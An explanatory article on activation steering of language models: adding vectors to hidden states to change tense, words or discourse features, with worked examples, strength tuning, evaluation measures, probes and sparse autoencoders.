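# Steering language models by editing hidden representations at the level of words, grammar and discourse

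## How editing a hidden representation changes what a model writes

Activation steering controls the text that a language model produces by changing numbers inside the model while it runs, without changing the prompt or retraining the model. The model holds its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, and the technique adds another list to them. Depending on the list added, the model may use emojis, put verbs in the past tense, or open its reply with a warning. These changes affect different levels of language, from single words to the whole response, but the arithmetic is the same for all of them.

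These edits require access to the model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of it comes from models with roughly 2 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest commercial systems may behave differently.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The surrounding software picks the most likely token or draws one at random, weighted by probability, then appends it to the text and runs the model again. An edit to a hidden representation can therefore affect tone or organisation only by changing these probabilities, one token at a time.

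The models in question are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. In GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, the list has 1,600 entries. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2-XL. Each layer has an attention part, which draws on the vectors at the current position and all earlier ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) sets out. Both parts add their results to the vector that came in:

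$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\text{feed-forward}}$$

A hidden state, $h_\ell$, is the vector for one token at layer $\ell$. The residual stream is the running sum that the layers build up. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the name reflects that each layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. A vector added to edit the hidden state at layer 10 therefore stays in the sum and reaches every later layer, unless a layer along the way cancels it.

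After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state to a standard size (normalisation) and multiplies it by a table that holds one vector per vocabulary token. Each product is a score for that token. The softmax function then turns the scores $s$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Small changes in score matter because a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. When a token gains one point on a rival, the ratio of its probability to the rival's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

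### The edit, with a worked example

The basic edit is a single addition:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is a hidden state, $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The model then continues from $h'$ as if it had computed that vector. The method assumes that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of hidden states, so that moving along the direction strengthens the concept. Researchers call this the linear representation hypothesis. Some targets may need more than one direction.

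A popular way to find $v$ is the difference of means. Someone runs the model on texts that show the target and on texts that do not, averages the hidden states on each side, and subtracts the second average from the first. Take an invented model whose hidden states have only three numbers, and let the target be the past tense. Suppose the hidden states at the end of four short texts are these:

| Text | Hidden state |
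|---|---|
| She walked home | (2, 2, 3) |
| They opened the door | (4, 0, 1) |
| She walks home | (1, 0, 3) |
| They open the door | (1, 0, 1) |

The past-tense average is (3, 1, 2) and the present-tense average is (1, 0, 2), so their difference is $v$ = (2, 1, 0). The third number, which distinguishes walking home from opening doors, cancels because each past-tense text is paired with a present-tense version of the same text. A single pair would have given (1, 2, 0) or (3, 0, 0), either of which mixes tense with features specific to that sentence.

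Given the prompt "The dog", the model's hidden state at the last token is (0, 1, 2). In this example, the vocabulary has three tokens, with output vectors (−1, 1, 1) for "barks", (1, 0, 1) for "barked" and (1, 1, −2) for "ago". A token's score is the sum of the pairwise products of its output vector and the hidden state. Without an edit, the scores are 3, 2 and −3, and the model writes "barks" with a probability of 73 percent. With $\alpha$ = 1, the hidden state becomes (2, 2, 2) and the scores become 2, 4 and 0, so "barked" is now the most likely token.

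| Strength α | "barks" | "barked" | "ago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0% | 26.8% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 11.7% | 86.7% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 94.7% | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 4.7% | 95.3% |

The bottom rows show what happens when the edit is too strong. "Ago" aligns with the past-tense direction more closely than "barked" does, so its score rises faster as $\alpha$ increases. At strength 8 the model writes "The dog ago", which refers to the past but is ungrammatical.

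The example leaves out the normalisation step and applies the edit right before the output. Real edits usually happen at an earlier layer. The remaining layers then compute on the altered state, and attention carries its effects to later tokens, so nobody can work out the result from the vector by hand.

### Early history

Steering a model by editing its hidden representations predates the current method. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) used a small topic or sentiment classifier and, at each step, computed and applied a change to the stored attention vectors that would raise the classifier's score. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) used gradient descent to find a vector that made a frozen GPT-2 reproduce one chosen sentence almost exactly. *Activation Addition* (Turner, Thiergart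 and colleagues, 2023) skipped the search and subtracted the hidden states of one prompt from those of another, such as "Hate" from "Love". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged such differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. Later papers often cite it as Rimsky et al. (2024).

### The choices every edit requires

The equation leaves several choices open. One is which texts to take the hidden states from, and at which token to read them. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice and kept the edit fixed. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on targets that included mentioning cats or coffee, writing in a given style, refusing, and producing readable nonsense. Steering succeeded 48 percent of the time on average when they read the last token of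 a prompt that asks for the behaviour, before any answer exists, compared with 20 percent when they averaged the hidden states over answers that already display the behaviour.

Their explanation is that the useful states are those in which the model is about to produce the target. By that standard, the worked example uses the weaker method, because it reads finished sentences. However, averaging over the prompt and answer together reached 43 percent and did slightly better than the prompt's last token on one of the three models. Each of these figures is the best result from a search over layers and strengths, so a first attempt would probably score lower.

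The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. Subramani and colleagues could recover sentences nearly perfectly by editing the middle of a 12-layer GPT-2, but hardly at all by editing just before the output, where little computation remains. For a vector about weddings in GPT-2-XL, Turner and colleagues got the strongest effect at layer 6 of 48. Panickssery and colleagues found that layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. No known formula predicts the best layer, so researchers usually try them all and keep the one that works.

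Researchers also edit different token positions. Turner and colleagues added their vector at the start of the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every position after the prompt. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, edited the last position each time the model generated a token. Editing every generated token can steer the model more effectively but damages its other abilities more, according to a survey of more than 130 papers by Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*.

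The size of the edit depends on both the strength $\alpha$ and the length of $v$, so a value of $\alpha$ is not meaningful by itself. Turner and colleagues typically used values between 3 and 15, while Panickssery and colleagues mostly stayed between −2 and 2. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods of making $v$ and found that, on two of its three models, one method needed strengths about twenty times larger than the other. Some researchers rescale every vector to length one, which makes strengths easier to compare, but they still have to find the right strength by trial and error.

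Finally, adding is not the only operation. To suppress a target one can subtract its vector, which is the same edit with a negative $\alpha$. In the worked example, $\alpha$ = −1 cuts the probability of "barked" from 27 to 2 percent. The alternative is to project the direction out:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

Projection removes the part of $h$ that points along $v$, so it cannot push the hidden state past neutral to the opposite side, as subtraction can. For "The dog", it changes $h$ from (0, 1, 2) to (−0.4, 0.8, 2), and the probability of "barked" falls only to 17 percent.

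Klerings and colleagues combined these operations to change tense and aspect (whether an action is, say, complete or ongoing). These come in more than two kinds, so removing the present does not by itself produce the future. They tried adding the target form's direction alone, adding it while subtracting the current form's direction, and adding it while projecting out the current form's direction.

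### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A difference of means is one of several sources of steering directions. Another is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from a hidden state whether the text has some property. The usual linear probe multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a weight, adds up the products, and squashes the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the list of weights $w$ until that number is near 1 for texts with the property and near 0 for the rest. Since $w$ has as many entries as the hidden state, one can use it as a steering vector.

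A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained without choosing a target concept in advance. From a large body of unlabelled hidden states, it learns to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions, called features, out of a set of many thousands. People or other language models then label a feature by inspecting the texts on which it is active, and a user who finds a suitable label can add that feature's direction. However, the autoencoder may not have learned the feature the user wants. Wehner and colleagues describe an engineer who looks for an honesty feature and finds none.

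In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the three on 500 concepts in Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They measured how well each direction detects a concept in text, where a score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and how well it steers, on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Source of the direction | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
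| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.17 |

The probes detected concepts as well as the differences of means did, but steered less than half as well. Evidently, a direction that separates two kinds of text does not always make a model write one kind instead of the other. The autoencoder did poorly partly because the automatic labels that Wu and colleagues used tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract features.

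The ranking of probes is less settled than the table suggests. Fan and colleagues found that probes did slightly better than differences of means on two models, including the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma, and much worse on a third. They chose not to use Wu and colleagues' concept list because many of its entries seemed too specific to apply to ordinary prompts, and the different choice of concepts may explain some of the disagreement.

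### Judging whether an edit worked

An output that only repeats the word "dog" does mention dogs, so a useful test of an edit must check for more than the target. Klerings and colleagues count an output as degenerate if it lacks a verb or repeats itself too much. They define efficacy as the share of outputs that show the target and are not degenerate. Selectivity is the share that also keep the other grammatical property unchanged. For example, an edit to tense should not change aspect. To detect the target, they feed each output back into the unedited model and apply their probes. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, but less independent than a human reader because it relies on the model's own representations.

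Wu and colleagues also require the output to respond to the instruction. A second language model gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. This mean heavily penalizes a low score on any one criterion, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0. If the concept is dogs, a fluent paragraph about dogs in reply to a question about tax would pass a test of concept and fluency alone but score 0 here. Success rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

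### Understeering and oversteering

Steering can fail in two ways: understeering, where the target does not appear, and oversteering, where the text no longer answers the prompt coherently. Fan and colleagues illustrate both with the question "What is machine learning?" and the target of adding emojis. An understeered reply is an ordinary definition, a successful one is a definition with emojis, and an oversteered one is a row of emojis.

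They generated 1.4 million steered replies from three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters and used another language model to sort the replies into the three outcomes. Its labels agreed well with human annotators' labels on a sample of 600. As the steering strength rose, understeering became steadily rarer and oversteering more common, so the success rate rose and then fell.

The worked example shows both halves of this curve. If the software always picks the most likely token, the edit changes the probabilities but not the text until $\alpha$ passes one third, when "barked" becomes more likely than "barks". The probability of "barked" keeps rising to a peak of 95 percent at about $\alpha$ = 1.8, then falls as "ago" becomes more likely.

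*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that this rise and fall is the normal pattern in a simplified model. Almost every token's probability peaks at a single steering strength. The exceptions are the few tokens statistically most associated with the target texts, whose probabilities keep rising and eventually leave little for other tokens. Tokens unrelated to the target peak at lower strengths than the target's own tokens, which is why a moderate edit works. The proof treats a concept as a fixed set of vocabulary tokens, which suits "joy" better than the past tense or a well-organised argument.

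Experiments on eleven real models showed the same rise and fall. At a steering strength of 200 towards joy, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", regardless of which continuation would have made sense.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out what happens in a full transformer when $\alpha v$ becomes very large. The model normalises its hidden state before computing the scores, so the original $h$ then contributes almost nothing. The next-token probabilities depend only on the steering vector and are the same for every prompt.

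The output gets measurably worse well before that point. Wu and colleagues found that raising the strength of the edit steadily lowered the score for following the instruction with every method they tested. In the earlier of the layers they edited, the score for the concept also rose and then fell as the strength increased.

Results on individual prompts can be more erratic than these averages. Subramani and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of "the taste is excellent!" from positive to negative. Edits at strengths of 0.5 and 1 changed nothing, 1.5 produced repetitive text about a bitter taste, and 2 succeeded with "the taste is unpleasant."

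In practice, people choose the steering strength by trial and error. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the text does not collapse, then choosing the strength below it that best brings out the target without exceeding a fixed loss of quality. Fan and colleagues found that some concepts go from understeering to oversteering within a small range of strengths, while others have a broad workable range, and that a strength tuned for one concept can easily fall outside the range for another.

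## What counts as a word-level, grammatical or discourse-level target

The evidence needed to show that an edit worked depends on what the edit was meant to change. A text search can show whether the model wrote "dog", but somebody has to read the response, and usually the prompt too, to decide whether it contains a warning. Linguistic levels classify targets by the unit of text that has the property being changed.

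### The three levels

A word-level target concerns which words occur, how they are spelled or what they mean. A grammatical target concerns the form of a clause or sentence, whatever words fill it. A discourse-level target concerns the response as a whole, or how its sentences relate to each other or to the prompt.

Swapping words separates word-level targets from grammatical ones. Changing "The dog barked" to "The cat slept" keeps the past tense but removes the mention of a dog. Moving a sentence to another setting identifies many discourse-level targets. "The floor is wet" is a warning when said to a visitor at the door and a plain report in a cleaning log. The words and grammar are the same in both settings, so being a warning must be a discourse-level property.

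| Level | Unit that has the property | Kinds | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | A word or fixed phrase | String, word, word sense | Text search; for senses, a reader or a judge model |
| Syntactic | A clause or sentence | Inflection, construction, sentence structure | Parser, part-of-speech tagger or probe |
| Discourse | Several sentences or the whole response, often together with the prompt | Relations, moves, register, persona | A reader or a judge model |

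A string is an exact sequence of characters. A word includes its inflected forms, so "banks" counts as "bank". A word sense is one meaning of a word, such as "bank" meaning a place that holds deposits rather than the side of a river. Checking the sense requires reading the neighbouring words, but the sense still belongs to a single word. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) steer towards nouns such as "bank" and describe their vectors as working on senses. However, they chose nouns for which one sense accounts for at least 70 percent of uses, so their experiments hardly separate steering towards a word from steering towards its main sense.

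Grammatical targets include inflection, which covers forms such as tense and number. They also include constructions, which are sentence patterns such as the passive or the cleft ("It was the dog that barked"), and sentence structure, which is the number, order and nesting of clauses.

Rhetorical Structure Theory, which Mann and Thompson developed in the 1980s, is a widely used account of relations between sentences. As Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Disco-RAG*, the theory divides a text into elementary discourse units, which are roughly clauses, and connects them by relations such as cause, contrast and elaboration. Often one unit is the nucleus, which carries the main point, and the other is a satellite, which supports it. In "The nurse opens the window. The room is too warm", the first sentence is the nucleus and the second is a satellite that gives its cause. The relation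 belongs to discourse because neither sentence is a cause by itself. The pair can in turn relate to a third unit, so the analysis of a whole text forms a tree. The theory does not cover the other three kinds of discourse target.

A move is something a writer or speaker does with a stretch of text, such as warning, asking or acknowledging. Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as formal or technical writing. A persona is a consistent character across a response, and it depends on moves as well as tone. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) compares a model's replies with those of tutors. In a lesson on ratios, one tutor praised the student and then explained that the student had to treat the 2 the same way as the 3. The unsteered model also had a friendly tone, but it left out the explanatory move and went straight to the next calculation.

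Checking for a target becomes less certain as targets move from words to grammar to discourse. A string search finds a word exactly. For grammar, Klerings and colleagues' best probes scored 1.00 for tense and 0.98 for aspect, where 1 is perfect. For discourse, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, asked a language model to name differences between steered and unsteered texts, and one person merged its 1,028 suggestions into 26 dimensions. The model then scored each text on these dimensions from 0 (absent) to 2 (strongly present). Eleven dimensions were dropped because the model and a human annotator disagreed too often about which text had more of the property. The remaining fifteen included formality, use of evidence and repetition. For the twelve of these that were not rare, agreement averaged 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fan and colleagues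 reached agreement of 0.83, but their annotators only had to say whether a named target was present and whether the answer was coherent.

Papers name these levels inconsistently. Elgaar and Amiri (2024), in *Multi-Attribute Linguistic Tuning for Controlled Paraphrase Generation*, trained a paraphrasing model (without steering vectors) to control 40 attributes, which they grouped as lexical, syntactic and discourse. Many of their discourse attributes are counts of names, such as those of places or laws. One can count names word by word, so these attributes are lexical targets by the definitions above.

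Taking the discourse label at face value can mislead readers into concluding that a word-by-word method handles discourse best. FUDGE, a rival method that reweights the candidates for each next word, had an error of 2.34 on the discourse group, the lowest of any method, compared with 3.62 for the best version of Elgaar and Amiri's own model. It did far worse than their model on words and grammar. Elgaar and Amiri explain that FUDGE can greatly reduce the discourse error by inserting a single name.

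### One passage, three edits

The passage about the nurse can show what each kind of edit should change and what it should leave alone.

| Target | Passage after an ideal edit | What must stay |
|---|---|---|
| None | The nurse opens the window. The room is too warm. | |
| Lexical: "doctor" in place of "nurse" | The doctor opens the window. The room is too warm. | Every other word, the present tense, the causal relation |
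| Syntactic: past tense | The nurse opened the window. The room was too warm. | The choice of verbs and nouns, the order, the causal relation |
| Discourse: contrast in place of cause | The nurse opens the window. The room is still too warm. | The people and events, the present tense |

The discourse edit adds only one word, "still", which turns the warmth from the reason for opening the window into a sign that opening it has not helped. The past-tense edit changes two words, one in each clause. The amount of text that changes is therefore a poor guide to the level of the target.

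### Level, place and reach

The level describes the target. It does not determine where the steering vector is added or how much of the text it changes. The vector may be added at one token or at every token, and at any layer.

Klerings and colleagues kept the target fixed by using the same past-tense vector each time, but varied the token where they added it. The prompt told an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to repeat the sentence "It is snowing."

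| Where they added the vector | Output |
|---|---|
| All verb tokens in the prompt | It was snowing. |
| Only the last verb token in the prompt | It is snowing. |
| The generated token before the verb ("It") | It was snowing. |
| The first generated verb token ("is") | It is snowing. |
| The last position at every generation step | It was a day… |

The target is syntactic in every row. A single edit at "It" was enough because the model chooses the next word from the hidden state at that token. An edit one token later would have been too late, since the model had already written "is". Editing at every step produced the past tense but changed more than the verb, and the output no longer mentioned the snow. The edit to the prompt's verbs affected a sentence the model had not yet begun. Klerings and colleagues examined only a handful of examples in this way, too few to estimate how often each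 position works.

Steering at one level can also affect another. When Adarsh and colleagues steered models towards behaviours such as preferring immediate rewards, the formality of the text often shifted.

### Hard cases

"Write in capitals" is a lexical target, concerned with spelling, even though it applies to the whole response. A response is in capitals exactly when each of its words is, so one can check the words one at a time. Similarly, "Use the past tense throughout" is a syntactic target because one can check it clause by clause.

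The instruction "be formal" involves words, grammar and discourse together. A writer can sound formal by choosing "purchase" over "buy", by avoiding contractions, or by stating the purpose of a letter before its details. None of these is necessary, and one "don't" does not make a formal letter informal. Readers judge formality from the whole response, so it is a discourse target even though much of the evidence is in the words and grammar. An edit that only made words like "purchase" more likely could raise a judge's formality score without changing the organisation. Researchers who claim to control register should therefore measure vocabulary, grammar and organisation separately. A mixed target like this may also need different steering directions in different contexts, a problem known as directional heterogeneity.

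In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with the aim of increasing redundancy, narrow it to immediate paraphrase, and narrow that to the instruction "Include the string '(i.e.,'". The string is a word-level target, whereas paraphrase is a relation between two stretches of text. Each can occur without the other, because "in other words" can introduce a paraphrase without the string, and a text can repeat "(i.e.," without paraphrasing anything. Xu and colleagues rank targets by how tightly each one specifies the output, from general intention to exact wording, rather than by linguistic scale.

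"Ask a clarifying question" combines all three levels. The question mark is a string, the interrogative form is grammatical, and whether the question clarifies anything depends on the prompt. "Which operating system do you use?" is a clarifying question when a user asks how to install a program, but not if the user has already named the system. Fan and colleagues' list of targets also includes ending with a question and asking a rhetorical question, which a check for question marks could not distinguish from asking a clarifying one.

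Fan and colleagues put the clarifying question in their middle group, with formal tone and the passive voice. Their highest group includes "mentions machine learning", which a single phrase can satisfy. Because benchmarks divide targets differently, a success rate for "high-level" targets may not measure success on discourse-level targets.

### What control at a level requires

Control at a level requires efficacy, selectivity, and evidence that the edit moved the intended level and not a correlate at another one.

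Steering is effective only if the target appears in the text, not just in a measurement of the model's representations. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered models of 7 and 32 billion parameters towards mathematical concepts while they answered prompts such as "How many seconds are in a week?" He then fed each answer back into the unedited model and measured how far its hidden states pointed along the concept's vector. At a moderate strength, this measurement moved in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in the larger model and 36 in the smaller one. Yet the smaller model almost never named the concept, with or without steering.

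Gangloff also calibrated the reading against text he had altered by hand. Inserting one sentence about a concept, without naming it, raised the reading by 0.15 standard deviations, and a judge model detected the difference. Stronger steering raised the reading by 0.21, but the judge detected almost no difference. Probes applied to a model's own output, as in the experiments on tense, could in principle also register a change that is barely noticeable in the text, but the sample outputs in those experiments visibly change tense.

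An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective, as *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) points out, so selectivity means little without efficacy. The paper therefore uses the harmonic mean of selectivity and completeness, where completeness measures how fully the target property changes. An intervention that does nothing scores poorly because its completeness is low. Klerings and colleagues instead avoid the problem by counting only successful edits as selective.

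*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these measures to grammatical tests that include agreement, clefts and subordinate clauses. It defines selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{d(p_{\text{after}},\, p_{\text{before}})}{d_{\max}}$$

Here $p$ is a probe's probabilities for a property that should not change, and $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. The denominator is the largest shift possible from the starting probabilities. Suppose an edit to tense changes an aspect probe's probabilities from 90 percent "simple" and 10 percent "progressive" to 60 and 40 percent. Then $d$ is 0.3, the largest possible shift is 0.9, and selectivity is 0.67. The measure that Klerings and colleagues use would show no change, because "simple" is still the more likely label.

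Both measures cover only properties for which someone has trained a probe. When Klerings and colleagues steered "He has thought about this" towards the past, the model wrote "He had not thought about anything else." The tense is now past and the aspect is still perfect, so the edit counts as effective and selective on those two properties, even though the sentence has also changed from affirmative to negative.

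For a family of related targets, one can apply each vector separately and record which targets appear. *Latent-IM* (2026) does this for conversational moves in a 7-billion-parameter speech model, using a classifier to label each reply. The vector for queries raised the share of queries from 5 to 96 percent, and the one for explanations raised their share from 7 to 70 percent, with limited increases in other moves. Those other moves include checks, in which a speaker asks for confirmation. Queries and checks can both be phrased as questions, so their separation is some evidence that the vectors do more than add question marks.

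A vector often picks up correlates of the target at the wrong level when it is built. Wang and colleagues warn that if the texts with the target are also longer, or differ in syntax or answer format, the difference of means contains those differences too. To build a vector from "treasury" to "bank", they contrast lists of clues for a guessing game, such as "money, finance, teller, account" for "bank" and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" for "treasury". The shared clues keep the topic constant, and a filter removes pairs of lists that differ in length by more than two tokens.

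Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show that a correlate can be misleading. They tested whether a 1-billion-parameter Llama model could tell if one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model never output "contradiction", even for "Alice is married to Bob" and "Alice is married to Alice". They subtracted the average hidden state of its wrong answers from that of its right ones and added the difference to its hidden states on the contradictory items only. Accuracy on those items rose to 100 percent, which made it look as if the edit had repaired the model's reasoning.

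Adding the same vector on items where one statement does follow from the other lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 40.4 percent, because the model now answered "contradiction" to many valid inferences. The right answer on contradictory items had always been the word "contradiction", so the vector had captured that word. On three other reasoning tests, directly raising the score of the answer label had the same effect as the vector.

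## Where words, grammar and discourse are encoded in the network

Anyone who edits hidden states has to pick a layer, which would take much less trial and error if words, grammar and discourse each had a known place in the network. Some researchers have looked for such places by reading a property from the hidden states, usually with a probe. Others change the hidden states and check whether the output changes. The two methods can disagree, and only the second shows where an edit works.

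### The older picture: from surface to meaning

Much of the early evidence comes from BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words and sees the text on both sides of the gap. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether its hidden states contain parse trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. They trained a matrix $B$ so that the squared distance between two words' hidden states, after multiplication by $B$, would match the number of links between the words in the tree:

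$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 \approx d_{\text{tree}}(i,j)$$

In "The dog that chased the cat barked", "cat" is next to "barked" but three links away in the syntax tree, through "chased" and "dog", while "dog" is only one link away. The probe, a simple linear map, recovered much of this structure from the hidden states. *SLAM* (2026), which builds directions for structural patterns in Gemma 2 models, still cites the result as background.

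In the same year, Tenney, Das and Pavlick, in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, gave their probes access to all of BERT's layers and measured which layers helped most. The layers most useful for identifying parts of speech came first, followed by those for sentence structure, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over most of the network.

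These findings suggest editing early layers to change grammar and later ones to change meaning. But BERT does not write text from left to right, and neither study edited representations. The survey *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that a linguistic property can be decoded from a model without playing a causal role in its predictions. In one early experiment the survey describes, Giulianelli and colleagues altered a model's encoding of singular and plural subjects and improved its accuracy on verb agreement, which shows that the model was using the information about grammatical number.

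### Why a readable property may not be steerable

If a probe can read a property from the hidden states at some layer, those states contain information about that property. But later layers may not use that information to choose words, so changing it may not change the text.

In the invented three-number model from the worked example, suppose that the hidden states of formal texts differ from those of informal ones only by the vector (3, 6, 2). A probe could separate the two kinds of text perfectly, and the difference of means would be (3, 6, 2). But adding this vector raises the scores of "barks", "barked" and "ago" by 5 each. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so "barks" keeps its probability of 73 percent at every steering strength.

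In real models, editing a property that a probe can detect may also fail to change the output for other reasons. A later layer can cancel the edit, or the model may get the same information from another token through attention. The property may also describe text already read and have little influence on the next word. In Wu and colleagues' larger-scale comparison, probes were good at detecting concepts but poor at steering.

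### Looking for linguistic features

Sparse autoencoders let researchers look for linguistic information in units smaller than whole layers. *LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses them to search for features that correspond to linguistic phenomena. According to *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), the first version of *LinguaLens* covered six areas of language, including phonetics and phonology. The published version drops those two and covers morphology, syntax, semantics and pragmatics (how meaning depends on the situation).

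The method compares sentences that differ, as far as possible, only in the phenomenon of interest, along with counterfactual versions that lack it. It then uses two scores to assess features. Representation confidence measures how well a feature identifies the phenomenon, and intervention confidence measures how well changing the feature controls the phenomenon in the output. Intervention confidence is the relevant score for steering, since a feature can track metaphors reliably without making the model produce any. Jing and colleagues report features for phenomena in all four areas and some control over the output.

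Other work on grammar also picks out a feature by reading activations, then edits it to test whether it has an effect. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) looks for features that represent a concept such as number in several languages at once. Its test sentences include "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars", which call for "were" and "was". For each concept, the researchers picked the multilingual feature whose activations were easiest to interpret. They then set it to a multiple of its highest observed value in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, editing only the last token at each generation step to prevent degenerate output.

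*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a feature's meaning so that a label such as "plural" has to fit both what activates the feature and what the feature does to the text. The definition treats the meaning of the prompt as a cause outside the model, and the features and generated tokens as variables that the model determines.

Features may not separate words from grammar. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) explains sparse autoencoders using an older theory in which a sentence's representation is a sum of terms, each combining a word with the position it fills. Its reference concepts are pairs such as "actor" as subject or "see" as verb. Unsurprisingly, autoencoders trained to find these pairs matched them better than ordinary autoencoders did. If models store words this way, an edit that adds "actor" as subject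 will strengthen both the word and the grammatical role, even if the user wanted only one.

### Temporal sparse autoencoders

Ordinary autoencoders tend to learn features for words more than for grammar or discourse. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) searched a public autoencoder trained on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and listed more than fifty features whose descriptions mention the word "the". They attribute this to the training method, which treats each token as unrelated to its neighbours.

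Their alternative assumes that a text has high-level properties, such as subject matter, that stay about the same from token to token, and low-level properties, such as grammatical form, that change more often. In a sentence about photosynthesis, a feature for plant biology should stay active throughout, while a feature for plural nouns should be active at "plants". They also assume that the high-level properties alone can approximately reconstruct the hidden state, and that the low-level ones supply the remaining detail.

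The autoencoder has about 16,000 features. The first 20 percent are high-level and the other 80 percent low-level. For a hidden state $x_t$ at token $t$, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{high}}\rVert^2 + \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_{\text{all}}\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$$

The first term is the error when only the high-level features reconstruct the state, and the second is the error when all of them do. The third is the contrastive term, with $\lambda$ = 1 in the main experiments. Training takes $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens from different texts. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the list of high-level feature values for text $i$ at token $t$, and $s$ is cosine similarity (1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for lists with no active feature in common), then one half of the term is

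$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

The other half is the same with the two tokens swapped. The fraction is large when a token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles tokens from other texts. With two texts, a token's similarity of 0.9 to its predecessor and 0.1 to the token from the other text gives a loss of 0.37. Features that never changed would give 0.9 for both and a loss of 0.69, so the autoencoder cannot achieve a low loss by keeping them constant. The low-level features have no such term and encode the remaining information.

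Bhalla and colleagues trained these autoencoders on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They then trained probes on the feature values to predict three labels for tokens in exam questions: the subject of the exam, which question the token came from, and its part of speech. The probes predicted subject and question significantly better than probes trained on two existing kinds of autoencoder, and predicted part of speech as well or slightly worse. The pattern held for both models and on two other sets of texts. On Gemma, the new autoencoder also reconstructed the hidden states about as well as the others, capturing 75 percent of their variance.

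The high-level and low-level features are not cleanly separated. High-level features varied more smoothly and contained more information about subject and question, but the paper's appendix shows that probes could read part of speech equally well from both groups. The balance also depends on the training settings. On Pythia, pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised the question-identification score by 0.11 and lowered the part-of-speech score by 0.10. Making half the features high-level had nearly the same effect.

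The assumption that grammar is local and discourse persists also has linguistic counterexamples. Grammar is often not local. In "The parents near the cars were", the plural subject has to influence the verb across three intervening words. At the discourse level, a persona or a formal register may persist, but a contrast between two sentences can depend on a single "still". Exam subject measures topic, so these results provide little evidence about warnings or the organisation of an argument.

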